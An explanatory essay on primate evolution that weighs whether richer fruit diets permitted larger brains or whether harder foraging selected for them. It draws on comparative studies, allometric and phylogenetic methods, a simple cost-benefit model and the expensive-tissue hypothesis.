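# Diet and brain size: does better food pay for large brains, or does finding it demand them?

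## The link between diet and brain size, and two ways to read it

Primates that live mainly on fruit (frugivores) tend to have larger brains than primates of similar body size that live mainly on leaves (folivores). DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, compared more than 140 species and found the difference even after correcting for body size and shared ancestry. Frugivores have about 25 percent more brain tissue than folivores of similar body size, according to KPBS's *What Gave Some Primates Bigger Brains?* (2017).

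Diet could correlate with brain size for two reasons. On the energetic reading, richer food supplies the energy that a large brain needs. On the demand reading, getting some foods favors animals with better cognition, which can remember where fruit grows and when it ripens. Either would produce the pattern that the study found. A similar question arises in machine learning when a trained network comes to run its own search procedure. Spare capacity in the network may have allowed the procedure to arise, or the training tasks may have rewarded it.

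### The 2017 comparison

The study grew out of a dispute over the social brain hypothesis, which holds that keeping track of relationships within a group demands a large brain. This had been the leading explanation of large primate brains for some twenty years. Its originator, the psychologist Robin Dunbar, had found that species in larger groups have a larger neocortex (a region associated with memory, learning and information processing) relative to the rest of the brain, but he found no such relationship between neocortex size and the share of fruit in the diet.

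In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, DeCasien recounts how she came to doubt this as a doctoral student at New York University, after reading two published studies that contradicted each other. One found the largest brains in monogamous species, the other in species in which several males and several females mate with one another, yet both reported support for the social brain hypothesis. The studies had used different sets of species, and most older studies covered fewer than 50.

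She and her co-authors therefore assembled a sample about three times as large. They left humans out because the human brain is exceptionally large and human societies have no single typical group size or mating system (DeCasien, 2017, *Food for thought*). The university's press release, *Why are primates big-brained?* (2017), lists four diet categories: leaf eaters (folivores), fruit eaters (frugivores), species that eat both, and omnivores, which also eat animal protein. The team measured social life by group size, social system (such as solitary or pair-living) and mating system.

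Frugivores and mixed fruit-and-leaf eaters had significantly larger brains than folivores. Omnivores did too, by a smaller margin, but their brains were significantly smaller than those of frugivores. That last result surprised the team. DeCasien suggested to KPBS that many of the omnivores, such as lemurs and lorises, eat insects, which may be as abundant as leaves and easy to catch. This is a guess made after the fact, and it relies on the demand reading. A purely energetic account explains the result less easily, since DeCasien classes small animals, like fruit, as high-quality food.

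None of the social measures, including group size and mating system, predicted relative brain size. The phrase "not sociality" in the study's title slightly overstates this result. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, warn that researchers in this field too often treat a statistically insignificant effect as an absent one. Dunbar objected that diet and group size are not rival explanations, and later re-analyses have produced conflicting results for both.

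Spider monkeys have larger brains than howler monkeys, though both live in South American rain forest in groups of about ten. Howlers spend the day eating leaves, while spider monkeys set out in small parties after sunrise to look for ripe fruit. This comparison is between species, so it gives no reason to think that an individual monkey or person grows a bigger brain by eating more fruit. It also relies on diets that field workers have recorded in living animals. According to the news report *Fruit fueled evolution of a bigger brain*, the team assumed that those diets had changed little over recent evolution.

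### Measuring a brain against a body

Large animals have large brains mostly because of their body size. In *Re-evaluating the link between brain size and behavioural ecology in primates*, Powell, Isler and Barton found that body size alone explained 77 percent of the variation in primate brain size in one dataset and 73 percent in another, so diet can help to explain only the rest.

Dividing brain weight by body weight does not solve the problem. A mouse lemur carries a brain of a little under 2 grams in a body of about 50 grams, which gives it a larger share of brain than a human, at about 2 percent. Brains grow more slowly than bodies across species, so small animals come out ahead on any simple ratio. Biologists instead fit what they call an allometric equation, a straight line on logarithmic scales:

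log(brain) = a + b log(body)

The slope, b, measures how fast expected brain size increases with body size. Grabowski and colleagues estimated it at 0.56 for primates, with a plausible range of 0.5 to 0.62. At a slope of 0.56, a species with twice the body mass of another should have a brain about 47 percent larger, because 2 to the power 0.56 is about 1.47. The intercept, a, sets the height of the line.

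A species' relative brain size is its distance above or below that line, called its residual. For example, if the intercept is −0.3 (a round number used only for illustration), the expected base-10 logarithm of brain size for a 5,000-gram monkey is −0.3 + 0.56 × 3.70, or 1.77, which corresponds to about 59 cubic centimeters. If the monkey's brain actually measures 74 cubic centimeters, its logarithm is 1.87 and the residual is about 0.10. Since 10 to that power is roughly 1.25, the brain is about a quarter larger than expected for the monkey's body mass. The reported gap between frugivores and folivores is about that size.

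In practice researchers seldom compute residuals first and then compare them across diets. Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021), in *Why big brains?*, note that the two-step method gives biased estimates, because ecological variables tend to vary with body mass. The usual remedy is to put body mass and diet into one equation:

log(brain) = a + b log(body) + c × (frugivore) + error

Here "frugivore" is 1 for a fruit-eating species and 0 for a leaf-eating one, and c is the difference that diet makes at a given body mass. A 25 percent gap in brain size corresponds to a c of about 0.097.

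Even the better method has a weakness, because relative brain size depends on body size as well as brain size. A lineage of leaf-eaters that evolved bigger bodies, perhaps to house a bigger gut, would drop below the line even if its brains did not shrink. Chambers and colleagues cite evidence that brain size in carnivores lags behind changes in body size over evolutionary time, though they report that researchers have found no such lag in primates.

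### Why species are not separate data points

An ordinary regression treats each species as independent evidence, but related species resemble one another for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. The several species of howler monkey, for example, all eat a lot of leaves and have modest brains, and they probably inherited both traits from a common ancestor. Counting each species separately would count one evolutionary event several times. With enough such clusters, a strong correlation could result from a few chance events early in the family tree.

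Phylogenetic regression deals with this by changing the assumption about errors. The researcher supplies a dated family tree, and the method assumes that the errors of two species are correlated in proportion to how much history they share, as they would be if brain size drifted at random along the branches. The errors are therefore nearly independent for species that diverged long ago and strongly correlated for close relatives.

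If two species share nine-tenths of their history, their errors have a correlation of 0.9 under the random-drift assumption. The pair then provides about as much evidence about their group's average brain size as 1.05 independent species (2 ÷ 1.9). But if one eats fruit and the other eats leaves, the pair is unusually informative about the link between diet and brain size, because little else has had time to diverge and the random difference between them has only a tenth of the variance it would have between unrelated species. Phylogenetic regression gives such contrasts more weight.

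Researchers estimate how strongly relatives resemble one another using a multiplier called Pagel's lambda, usually between 0 and 1, which scales the expected resemblance. At 0 the tree has no influence and the method reduces to ordinary regression, and at 1 the resemblance fully matches the random-drift model. Powell and colleagues estimated lambda at close to 1 in their main analyses of primate brain size, so ancestry matters considerably here. A correlation that remains after the correction is more credible, but the correction can't show whether food removed a limit on brain size or the need to find it favored better brains.

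### What a brain costs to run

The energetic reading starts from the fact that brain tissue uses a lot of energy. The adult human brain makes up only 2 percent of body mass but accounts for about 20 percent of the energy the body uses at rest. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, a paper on human brain development, gives lower figures for other animals, at 3 to 4 percent for most mammals and about 8 percent for anthropoid primates (monkeys and apes).

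If the brain accounts for 8 percent of a monkey's resting energy use, a quarter more brain tissue would raise the total by about 2 percent, assuming the brain's energy use grows in proportion to its size. An adult with a steady food supply could probably manage that, but it would need the extra energy all the time, including in the lean season.

A child's brain uses a larger share of the body's energy than an adult's. For *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* (2014), Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues combined existing PET scans, which track glucose uptake, with MRI scans to calculate how much glucose the human brain uses from birth to adulthood. At birth, the brain's glucose use was equivalent to 52.5 percent of resting metabolism in males and 59.8 percent in females. It peaked in childhood at about 66 percent in males and 65 percent in females, which is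 more than 40 percent of the child's total daily energy needs, including activity and growth. Northwestern University's *A long childhood feeds the hungry human brain* (2014) puts the peak at around age four to five.

These figures replaced earlier estimates that put the burden highest at birth, with values as high as 87 percent in newborns and 44 percent at age five. The team also found that children's bodies grow most slowly at the ages when the brain uses the most glucose, and that growth speeds up again as the brain's demand falls. This timing would be expected if brain and body compete for a limited supply of energy. The evidence comes from a single, very large-brained species, so the percentages should not be applied to a young howler monkey. It is safer to generalize that whoever feeds a growing primate is also supplying energy for its brain.

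### Leaves as food

Leaves are plentiful and easy to find but hard to digest. Much of a leaf's nutrient content is inside cell walls made of cellulose and other fibers, and primates do not make the enzymes that break cellulose down. Folivores depend on gut bacteria to ferment the leaves and release nutrients that the animal can absorb.

Fermentation is slow and takes up room. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* describes how an animal that ferments food in its stomach has to stop eating once the stomach is full, and can do little else while bacteria break down the food. This limits how much food the animal can process, as well as how much it extracts from each mouthful. Colobus monkeys and their relatives fit this description closely. Howlers ferment their leaves in the hindgut instead, but they also need time and gut space to get energy from them.

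Ripe fruit contains sugars that an animal can absorb quickly. It therefore has higher diet quality, meaning that it yields more usable energy for the effort of digesting it. The *Evolutionary lags* paper treats a switch to richer food as one way of supplying the energy for a larger brain, and it reports a test that supports this. Across 24 contrasts between related lineages, a rise in the share of fruit in the diet went with a rise in relative brain size, with a correlation of 0.415. That would account for about 17 percent of the variation. The test is small, and its result fits the demand reading equally well, because a lineage that turns to fruit also has to find it.

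### An old correlation and its two readings

The link between fruit-eating and larger brains was reported long before the 2017 study. Clutton-Brock and Harvey (1980), in *Primates, brains and ecology*, found that within primate families, leaf-eaters have smaller brains for their body size than fruit-eaters. Their sample was small, with at most 30 species, and phylogenetic regression did not yet exist. Comparing species within families was a sensible partial substitute because it holds much of their ancestry constant. They also found that relative brain size varied with home range, the area over which an animal travels. In the same year, Harvey, Clutton-Brock and Mace (1980), in *Brain size and ecology in small mammals and primates*, reported that brain size was similarly associated with diet and foraging strategy in small mammals.

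Researchers first read these correlations mainly as signs of cognitive demand. Deaner and colleagues (2000), in *Comparative tests of primate cognition*, describe frugivory and home range as variables thought to reflect the need to map food in space and time. Fruit comes in scattered patches, each tree ripens on its own schedule, and many fruits have a tough skin to get through. But fruit also provides more energy than leaves, so a species that switches from leaves to fruit faces harder foraging and gets more calories at the same time.

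DeCasien and colleagues offer both explanations. In their abstract, they give spatial memory and the extraction of hard-to-reach food as possible reasons for the link, and in the same sentence they add "overcoming metabolic constraints". Accounts written for the public were less careful to include both. In its press release, the university called the results evidence of the cognitive demands of obtaining certain foods. *Fruit fueled evolution of a bigger brain* explained the same finding in terms of energy, with fruit fueling bulkier brains. The study's data are consistent with both explanations but don't establish either.

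At least in interviews, DeCasien favored a loop that joins the two explanations. Better food "lifted the constraint to developing a big brain", she told IBTimes UK (*What primates eat predicts how big their brains will be*), and the bigger brain then helped the animal find fruit that was harder to locate. She described a similar loop to Scientific American (*Food for Thought*), calling higher-quality food a necessary part of meeting a large brain's energy needs. The loop is plausible, but it combines two separate causal claims. Richer food might have lifted a limit in a lineage that gained nothing from cleverer foraging, and a lineage that already had energy to spare might still have benefited from foraging more cleverly.

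## What it means for food to permit a larger brain or to select for one

Researchers have found evidence for every major hypothesis about why primates have large brains, including some that seem to contradict one another. In *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, Dunbar and Shultz (2017) attribute this to confusion between different kinds of explanation, which they sort into causes, constraints and consequences.

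A cause is a selection pressure, a problem that larger-brained animals solve better, which lets them leave more offspring. A constraint is a limit, usually physiological, that a lineage has to overcome before it can evolve a larger brain. A consequence is another use for a large brain that evolved for a different reason. Suppose monkeys were safer from predators in large groups, and keeping a large group together took a bigger brain. Group life would then be the cause, and the energy needed to run the bigger brain would be a constraint. If the bigger brain also made the monkeys good at cracking nuts, that would be a consequence.

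This is close to what Dunbar and Shultz think happened. They rely on path analysis, which uses regression results to compare possible chains of cause among several variables. In their preferred chain, predation risk favors larger groups, larger groups favor better social cognition, and the brain that supports it uses more energy. Better foraging comes last, as a by-product that helps supply that energy.

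In this scheme, diet is a constraint, as is metabolic rate. Overcoming a constraint is "necessary, but not sufficient" for a large brain to evolve, because selection does not favor energy-hungry tissue merely because an animal can get enough energy to maintain it. In *Four errors and a fallacy* (2023), Dunbar and Shultz added that if a large brain stops being useful, selection should shrink it because of the energy it uses. They think this has happened several times in carnivores and hoofed mammals, but very rarely in primates.

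Food permits a larger brain if it removes a limit that kept the brain from growing, as the energetic reading proposes. It selects for a larger brain if it causes individuals with more brain tissue to leave more surviving offspring, as the demand reading proposes.

### Dunbar's objection to the 2017 comparison

When DeCasien and her colleagues reported that diet predicted primate brain size and sociality did not, Dunbar told Smithsonian Magazine that the study had a "serious flaw" in its structure. He said that diet is a constraint on brain size while sociality is a cause, so the two are complementary and testing them against each other is a mistake.

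The 2023 paper describes how group size may have favored a larger brain, which could evolve only if the animal's energy intake also increased. Diet would then correlate closely with brain size without having driven the change. Using a regression to test diet against group size assumes instead that one or the other enlarged the brain. In this case, the regression could also understate the effect of group size, since diet would carry some of the same information.

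That is a fair warning about how to read the result, but it doesn't establish that diet is only a constraint. DeCasien told the same magazine that a better diet makes a larger brain possible but "still doesn't explain why it would be advantageous". She attributed the advantage to the difficulty of finding good fruit, so in her account fruit provides both the energy for a larger brain and a reason for it to evolve.

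Dunbar and Shultz's scheme allows diet both to constrain brain size and to select for larger brains. In 2017 they listed food-finding among the possible causes but rejected it as a general explanation on the evidence. One of their arguments is that most primate species show no inventive feeding behavior while a few show a lot, a pattern unlikely to explain brain sizes that vary by degrees. They later wrote that diet might be a selection pressure, a cost or a by-product, and that it always constrains brain size, even where it also selects for larger brains.

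To show that finding food is a cause of larger brains, researchers need evidence that better foragers leave more offspring. The only direct evidence that Dunbar and Shultz could find in 2017 came from Stuart Altmann's study of female baboons. Females whose diets as yearlings were closer to the best mix of energy and protein lived longer and had more young. Dunbar and Shultz consider the result convincing, although it rests on six animals. It doesn't show whether the better foragers had larger brains.

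### A model of costs and benefits

A small model helps to show how far the division between causes and constraints holds up. It is only an illustration, with numbers chosen for convenience. Let b be brain size for a given body size, in arbitrary units, and let fitness depend on it as follows:

fitness = d ln(b) − c b

The first term is the benefit of cognition, where d measures how much cognition raises fitness in a given environment. The logarithm makes returns diminish, so each doubling of brain size adds the same benefit. The second term subtracts c units of fitness for each unit of brain tissue, because the animal can't spend the energy that tissue uses on growing or breeding.

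Fitness peaks where a little more brain would add exactly as much benefit as cost. The added benefit is d/b and the added cost is c, so the best brain size is

b* = d/c

With d = 10 and c = 1, the best brain size is 10. If the species switches to richer food, energy becomes easier to get, which lowers c to 0.8 and raises the best brain size to 12.5. The best size also rises to 12.5 if the food is no richer but harder to find, so that d rises to 12.5 and c stays at 1. Either change enlarges the brain by 25 percent, about the gap between frugivores and folivores. Since only the ratio of d to c matters, we can't tell from brain size alone which of them changed.

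In the model, permitting a larger brain is also hard to separate from selecting for one. When c falls to 0.8, an animal with a brain of 10 would gain 1 unit of fitness for each small unit of extra brain and lose only 0.8. Animals with slightly larger brains therefore leave more offspring, which is selection for a larger brain by any ordinary definition, even though life has become no more demanding. *How Humans Evolved Large Brains* (Isler and van Schaik, 2014) makes the same point without the algebra. Selection favors a larger brain only if the benefits outweigh the disadvantages, so an explanation that covers only one of these is incomplete. *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search*, a study of guppies, likewise attributes the variety of vertebrate brain sizes to different balances between energy demands and cognitive benefits.

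Easier access to energy enlarges a brain only if the brain is useful for something, and this is the part of "necessary, but not sufficient" that holds up. If d is zero, lowering c will not make the brain grow. But a factor that can't produce a large brain by itself could still explain why some species have larger brains than others. If cognition were equally useful in every species, all the differences in b* would come from differences in c.

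Isler and van Schaik argue that most animals would probably benefit from being smarter if larger brains needed no extra energy, so differences in how well species can supply that energy may explain most of the variation in brain size among living primates. Lemurs, for example, seem to face social challenges similar to those of monkeys, yet they have smaller brains. The reason primates have large brains at all may therefore differ from the reason fruit-eaters have larger brains than leaf-eaters.

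In the model, the two causes differ in their effect on the brain's total cost, c times b. This starts at 10, stays at 10 after the switch to richer food (0.8 × 12.5), and rises to 12.5 after the rise in difficulty. A lineage whose brain grew because cognition became more useful should therefore have given up something else, perhaps by growing more slowly or having fewer young, but a lineage whose food became richer need not have. The total stays at exactly 10 because of the logarithm, but in any version of the model a larger brain has a higher total cost if the cost per unit stays the same.

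### When energy is the binding limit

So far, the energy burden of a brain has risen smoothly with its size, but energy can also set a hard limit on brain size. Let E be the largest brain an animal's food supply can sustain, in the same units as b. The species will then evolve a brain of size d/c or E, whichever is smaller.

With d = 10 and c = 1 again, the best brain size is 10. If E is 15, raising it to 20 doesn't change brain size, because the animal already had more energy than it needed. The drawbacks of brain tissue beyond 10 would outweigh its benefits, so animals that used the surplus for breeding would do better. If E is 8, the brain stops at 8 even though a larger one would be better. Raising E to 10 then allows the brain to grow by a quarter.

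| Value of cognition (d) | Cost per unit (c) | Energy ceiling (E) | Best size without a ceiling | Size that evolves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 1 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 12.5 | 1 | 15 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| 12.5 | 1 | 8 | 12.5 | 8 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The binding limit is the one factor that would change the outcome if relaxed. Energy supply is the binding limit when the ceiling is 8 but not when it is 15, so spare energy alone does not enlarge the brain. The table also shows that raising d from 10 to 12.5 has no effect when the ceiling is 8, so a species could face a much harder foraging problem and still not evolve a larger brain.

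Here, food permits a larger brain in the strictest sense. Raising E from 8 to 10 doesn't change the benefit or cost of any piece of brain tissue. Selection already favored a larger brain, but the food supply prevented it.

Some researchers think that most animals are near such a ceiling. *The economics of brain size evolution in vertebrates* (Heldstab, Isler and colleagues, 2022) describes the hypothesis that every species would benefit from as large a brain as possible, provided that the energy for it is constantly available. The supply must be constant because even a temporary interruption can damage the brain. A starving animal can burn fat, but the ketones it makes from fat cover only about 60 to 70 percent of the brain's energy needs. The ceiling therefore depends more on the worst part of the year than on the average. A forest full of fruit for ten months and nearly bare for two might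 support only a modest brain. Heldstab and colleagues cite Bornean orangutans, whose brains appear to have shrunk in response to long fruit shortages.

Lean seasons can also make cognition more valuable, since a clever animal may avoid starvation by finding other foods. Biologists call this cognitive buffering. The same shortage could lower E and raise d, and its effect on brain size would depend on which of them was limiting it.

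Dunbar and Shultz doubt that energy is usually what limits large-bodied primates. They cite studies in which food shortage began to reduce fertility only after animals had lost more than about 15 percent of their body mass, and they argue that predation is often the more serious threat. If they are right, many primates have energy to spare as adults. The model can reconcile this with their statement that diet always acts as a brake, because a species well below its ceiling still incurs c for every unit of brain. Spare energy in adults also does not show that a mother has enough for her infant's growing brain.

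The binding limit may also be time rather than energy. Dunbar and Shultz cite a model in which leaf-eating *Colobus* monkeys spend so long fermenting their food that they have too little time for the grooming needed to hold a large group together. If they ate more fruit, as the related *Piliocolobus* monkeys do, they could live in larger groups. The change of diet would then matter because it freed time, even if the monkeys already had plenty of energy.

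### Four causal structures

Fruit is usually richer than leaves and harder to find, so species whose food is rich but easy to find, or poor but hard to get, would be more informative than fruit-eaters. The brain size we should expect in those species depends on how diet and brain size are connected.

The simplest possibility is that richer food permits a larger brain. A larger brain would already have been useful, for whatever reason, and richer food supplied the energy it needed. If so, species whose food is rich and easy to find should have brains about as large as those of species that have to search for equally rich food. Species with poor food should have small brains however hard they work to get it. A small-brained species with rich, easily found food wouldn't refute this by itself, since something other than energy might have limited its brain size.

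If diet selects for a larger brain, brain size should depend on how hard the food is to get, not how rich it is. Species that eat rich food that is easy to find should have brains no larger than those of species that eat equally accessible leaves. Species that eat poor food that is hard to get should have larger brains, but only as large as their energy supply allows. If these species turned out to have small brains, the reason could be that getting the food takes little cognition or that they get too little energy to support a larger brain.

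Negative results are ambiguous for both explanations, and positive results are more useful. If large brains were consistently found in species that eat rich, easily obtained food, the demands of foraging would be hard to use as an explanation, and if they were found in species that eat poor, hard-to-get food, that would be equally hard to reconcile with the claim that rich food permits them.

The third structure reverses the direction of cause. The brain grows for some reason other than diet, such as group life, and the species then needs richer food. Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind (2019), in *Whatever you want*, list this as the alternative to the idea that hard-to-find fruit favors larger brains, and Dunbar and Shultz favor a version of it. Under this structure, the difficulty of finding food would make no difference to brain size. Among species with rich, easy food, brain size should vary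 with group life or whatever else drives it, and many of them could have small brains. Among species with poor food, large brains should be rare whatever the animals' social life, because their diet could not support them.

Richer food permitting a larger brain looks a lot like a larger brain requiring richer food, since a large brain depends on rich food either way. In the first case, a larger brain was already beneficial and the food improved, while in the second, a larger brain became beneficial and the diet had to follow. The order of events on a family tree might separate the two, but Dunbar and Shultz warn that traits often evolve too closely together for the dates to show which came first.

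The last possibility is the feedback loop between better food and larger brains that DeCasien described. Dunbar told Smithsonian Magazine that this amounts to saying that better diets drove the evolution of large brains so as to allow better diets. His objection has some force as a complaint about purpose, but a loop that runs over many generations isn't circular. Slightly larger-brained animals find better fruit, which makes it easier for their descendants to support still larger brains. *Brain size, gut size and cognitive abilities* describes a related route, in which better cognition leads to better food, which allows a smaller gut, and the energy saved on the gut goes to the brain.

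The model can show what such a loop adds. Suppose that every 10 percent increase in brain size improves the diet enough to cut c by about 5 percent. If some outside change first makes food easy enough to get that the best brain size rises from 10 to 11, the larger brain lowers c again, and the best size rises to about 11.5, then 11.8, and eventually settles at 12.1. The loop roughly doubles the initial increase. The brain would end up the same size if harder foraging had caused the same initial increase.

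Ben-Dor and Barkai (2026), in *Through Time and Across Traits*, argue that if the benefit of a larger brain stays constant and its drawbacks don't shrink, the brain reaches its best size and stays there. An explanation of continued brain growth in human evolution therefore has to show why the benefits kept exceeding the drawbacks. A feedback loop between diet and brain size can explain this only as long as each increase in brain size still improves the diet enough.

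If this distinction holds, food that only permits a larger brain, or only selects for one, would not lead to the largest brains. Rich food that is easy to find might start an increase in brain size, but cleverer animals would gain little by being better at finding it. Poor food that is hard to get would favour cleverer animals but provide too little energy to support larger brains. The largest brains should belong to species whose food is both rich and hard to find, and richness and difficulty should have more effect together than separately.

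The omnivores in DeCasien's sample have intermediate-sized brains, and if her guess that insects are easily caught is right, their food is close to being both rich and easy to get. The richness of food might then explain part of the difference in brain size between folivores and frugivores, and the difficulty of getting it might explain the rest.

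## How adults might pay for a larger brain

In *The Expensive-Tissue Hypothesis*, Aiello and Wheeler (1995) proposed that the energy for a larger brain comes from the rest of the body using less, mainly because the gut is smaller. Richer food could instead support a larger brain by bringing in more energy, but they doubted this because large-brained mammals did not seem to use more energy at rest than small-brained mammals of the same size.

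### The human energy budget

The hypothesis starts from how much energy brain tissue uses. Aiello, in *Brains and guts in human evolution*, puts it at 11.2 watts per kilogram, more than 22 times the figure for resting muscle. The brain of a 65-kilogram person uses 14.6 watts, while the brain of an average mammal of that weight would use about 3. If the rest of the human body used as much energy as it does in other mammals of that weight, the human basal metabolic rate (the energy the body uses at rest) would be unusually high. Aiello reports that it is about normal for a mammal of human size, so some other part of the body must use less.

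Reducing muscle would save little energy because each kilogram uses so little. To offset the enlargement of the human brain, about 19 kilograms of muscle, or 70 percent of the total, would have to turn into tissue that used no energy. Four other organs use about as much energy per kilogram as the brain, or more. Together with the brain, they make up just under 7 percent of body mass and account for nearly 70 percent of the basal metabolic rate.

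| Tissue | Mass (kg) | Watts per kg | Total watts | Share of basal metabolic rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 1.3 | 11.2 | 14.6 | 16.1% |
| Heart | 0.3 | 32.3 | 9.7 | 10.7% |
| Kidneys | 0.3 | 23.3 | 7.0 | 7.7% |
| Liver | 1.4 | 12.2 | 17.1 | 18.9% |
| Gut | 1.1 | 12.2 | 13.4 | 14.8% |
| Skeletal muscle | 27.0 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 14.9% |

To find out which organ had shrunk, Aiello and Wheeler compared these masses with the ones they would expect in a primate of human size. They used allometric lines like those that define relative brain size. For the brains of monkeys and apes, the line is

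log(brain in grams) = 1.35 + 0.72 log(body in kilograms)

The line relating brain size to body size in primates predicts a brain of about 450 grams for a 65-kilogram primate, so the human brain is about 850 grams larger than predicted. The line for the gut predicts about 1.9 kilograms, and the human gut is 781 grams smaller than that. The extra brain tissue uses about 9.5 watts, at 11.2 watts per kilogram, and the missing gut tissue would have used about the same amount, at 12.2 watts per kilogram.

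The two figures match almost exactly, though some of the agreement must be luck. The expected gut mass comes from a line based on 22 species, and a 10 percent error in it would change the saving by 2.3 watts. The general result doesn't depend on an exact match. Human hearts and kidneys are about as heavy as expected and the liver is only a little light, so the gut accounts for nearly all of the shortfall.

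Aiello argues that, of the organs that use a lot of energy, only the gut could have shrunk enough to free energy for a larger brain. The heart has to be large enough to pump blood around the body, and the kidneys have to concentrate urine. The liver stores the glucose that the brain needs and releases it steadily, so a larger brain probably needs a liver at least as large as before. Gut size, however, depends on diet as well as body size. An animal that eats sugary fruit, oily seeds or meat can manage with a smaller and simpler gut than one that has to ferment leaves.

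The same balance seemed to hold in other primates. Lar gibbons spend more time eating fruit than leaves, and they have smaller guts and larger brains for their size than siamangs, close relatives that eat more leaves. Two species of Asian leaf monkey differ in the same way. Across 18 species of monkey and ape, relative gut size and relative brain size correlated at −0.69, so one would account for about half of the variation in the other. The calculation treated related species as independent, but the differences between close relatives are harder to attribute to shared ancestry.

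On this account, fruit helps support a larger brain because it takes less gut to digest, even if the animal takes in no more energy than before. In the earlier model, a smaller gut raises the ceiling E. Aiello calls diet a "prime releaser" of brain growth, as opposed to a "prime mover", which is close to the distinction between permitting a larger brain and selecting for one. She adds that diet might also be a prime mover, but her argument does not depend on this.

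### Do large brains come with higher metabolism?

Later, larger datasets weakened the premise that metabolic rate does not rise with brain size. Isler and van Schaik found that mammals with relatively large brains tend to have high basal metabolic rates, after correcting for body mass and ancestry. Among primates, metabolic rate accounted for up to 35 percent of the variation in relative brain size. Primates with richer diets also had higher metabolic rates, once the analysis allowed for the unusually slow metabolism of lemurs and lorises. Richer food may therefore bring in more energy, although larger-brained animals may also be better at finding rich food.

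Humans may not be an exception, although their supposedly ordinary metabolism motivated the hypothesis. *Metabolic acceleration and the evolution of human brain size and life history* (2016) compared total daily energy use in humans and great apes, allowing for body size and physical activity. Humans used about 400 kilocalories a day more than chimpanzees and bonobos, 635 more than gorillas and 820 more than orangutans, and a higher basal metabolic rate explained much of the difference. The extra 9.5 watts in Aiello and Wheeler's budget comes to just under 200 kilocalories a day, so humans' higher energy use could more than meet the brain's extra needs.

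Both findings about humans could be right, because Aiello and Wheeler compared human metabolism with that of an average mammal, while the 2016 study compared it with that of apes. A lineage could also shrink its gut and raise its energy use. But if total energy use rose, a smaller gut is no longer the only way to supply a larger brain, and the close match between brain and gut is weaker evidence that the smaller gut made the larger brain possible.

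### A test on 100 species

The hypothesis also predicts that species with larger brains should have smaller guts. Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler (2011), in *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size*, tested this in 100 species of mammal, including 23 primates. Most earlier work had taken organ weights from scattered publications. Navarrete spent more than two years dissecting fresh or frozen carcasses and weighing the organs herself, according to National Geographic's *Did humans trade guts for brains?*

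The team measured brains and organs against fat-free body mass. If two animals had the same size brain and gut and the same 5 kilograms of lean tissue, but one also carried a kilogram of fat, comparing them by total weight would mislead. At the slope of 0.56 given earlier, the fatter animal's brain would appear about 10 percent smaller for its body size than the leaner animal's, and its gut would look too small as well. Across many species, this would make relative brain size and relative gut size appear to rise and fall together, which could hide a real trade-off between them.

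Even with the correction, Navarrete and colleagues found no negative relationship between brain size and the size of the gut or any other costly organ, and concluded that this refuted the expensive tissue hypothesis. Among the 23 primates, relative brain size increased with the size of the heart and gut. Isler told National Geographic that the correction may have been incomplete, because some small-brained primates such as lemurs store fat in unusual places, including their tails. If the dissections missed some of this fat, the lean mass figures for those species would be too high, and their brains and guts would both seem too small.

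Aiello and Wheeler, who proposed the hypothesis, replied that they had meant it to explain humans, not all mammals. Their original paper did allow for other ways of supplying the energy for a larger brain. This answers the objection about mammals in general, but not the one about primates. Aiello had written that the balance between brain and gut also seemed to hold in non-human primates, and that any of them would need a high-quality diet to have a large brain. Without the primate correlation, the evidence consists largely of one species with a large brain and a small gut. Isler and van Schaik were later more cautious than in 2011. They rejected the trade-off as a general principle but allowed that it might still explain the difference between humans and great apes. Settling that would require better data on the body composition of apes.

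Navarrete and her colleagues did find a trade-off with fat. Across the 100 mammals, species with larger brains had less of it. Live Science's *Costs of 'Expensive' Human Brain Still Up For Debate* notes that the pattern was strongest in wild animals and in females, but it disappeared among the primates. Humans are a clear exception, since fat makes up 14 to 26 percent of a healthy adult's body and only 3 to 10 percent of a chimpanzee's or bonobo's.

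Fat does not belong among the organs that might free up energy for a larger brain, because it uses little energy itself. Its main drawbacks are the effort of carrying it and a slower escape from predators. The researchers think fat reserves and cognitive buffering are alternative forms of insurance against starvation, so their explanation already assumes that a larger brain makes an animal better at finding food.

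### More ways to pay

By then, Isler and van Schaik had proposed a broader account in *The Expensive Brain* (2009). They argued that a species can fuel a larger brain by raising its total energy turnover, by using less energy for another function, or by doing both. It might use less for digestion, movement, or production, which in biology means growth and reproduction. The expensive tissue hypothesis is then a special case, in which the species saves energy on digestion. Mothers also supply some of the energy, during the brain's early growth.

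As bookkeeping, the claim is simple:

total energy use = brain + digestion + movement + production + everything else

If an animal's brain uses 10 more units of energy, its total energy use must rise by 10 units, its other uses must fall by 10, or some of each. No observation could contradict this, because it is arithmetic. It also makes failed tests easy to excuse. If a large-brained species has a gut of ordinary size, perhaps it uses less energy to move, and if it doesn't, perhaps it breeds more slowly.

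The hypothesis is testable if it predicts how a particular kind of animal should save energy. Mammals that bear litters of helpless young can do so by having fewer per litter, but those that bear a single, well-developed infant at a time cannot. *The Expensive Brain* reports that, in a large sample of mammals, larger brains went with a longer period of immaturity in the single-infant species and with smaller litters in the others. In both groups, larger-brained species had fewer young per year. A rival explanation holds that large-brained animals grow up slowly because they have a lot to learn. The data did not fit this explanation, which predicts that larger brains should go with longer immaturity in all mammals.

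Movement has received less attention. Isler and van Schaik compared 194 bird species and found that those with larger brains tended to have smaller flight muscles. Muscle uses little energy at rest, but during takeoff or a long migration it might compete with the brain for fuel. The evidence from mammals is mixed. Primates have less muscle than other mammals, yet mammals with larger brains tend to have a greater capacity for exercise.

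Isler and van Schaik also suggest why trade-offs might be hard to detect. A major change in diet or locomotion may happen only once, near the origin of a whole group, so that all its members inherit both the energy saving and the larger brain. Phylogenetic regression would then give the correlation little weight because it reflects a single event. The statistical point is reasonable, but the same argument could be used to defend almost any trade-off that fails to show up among related species.

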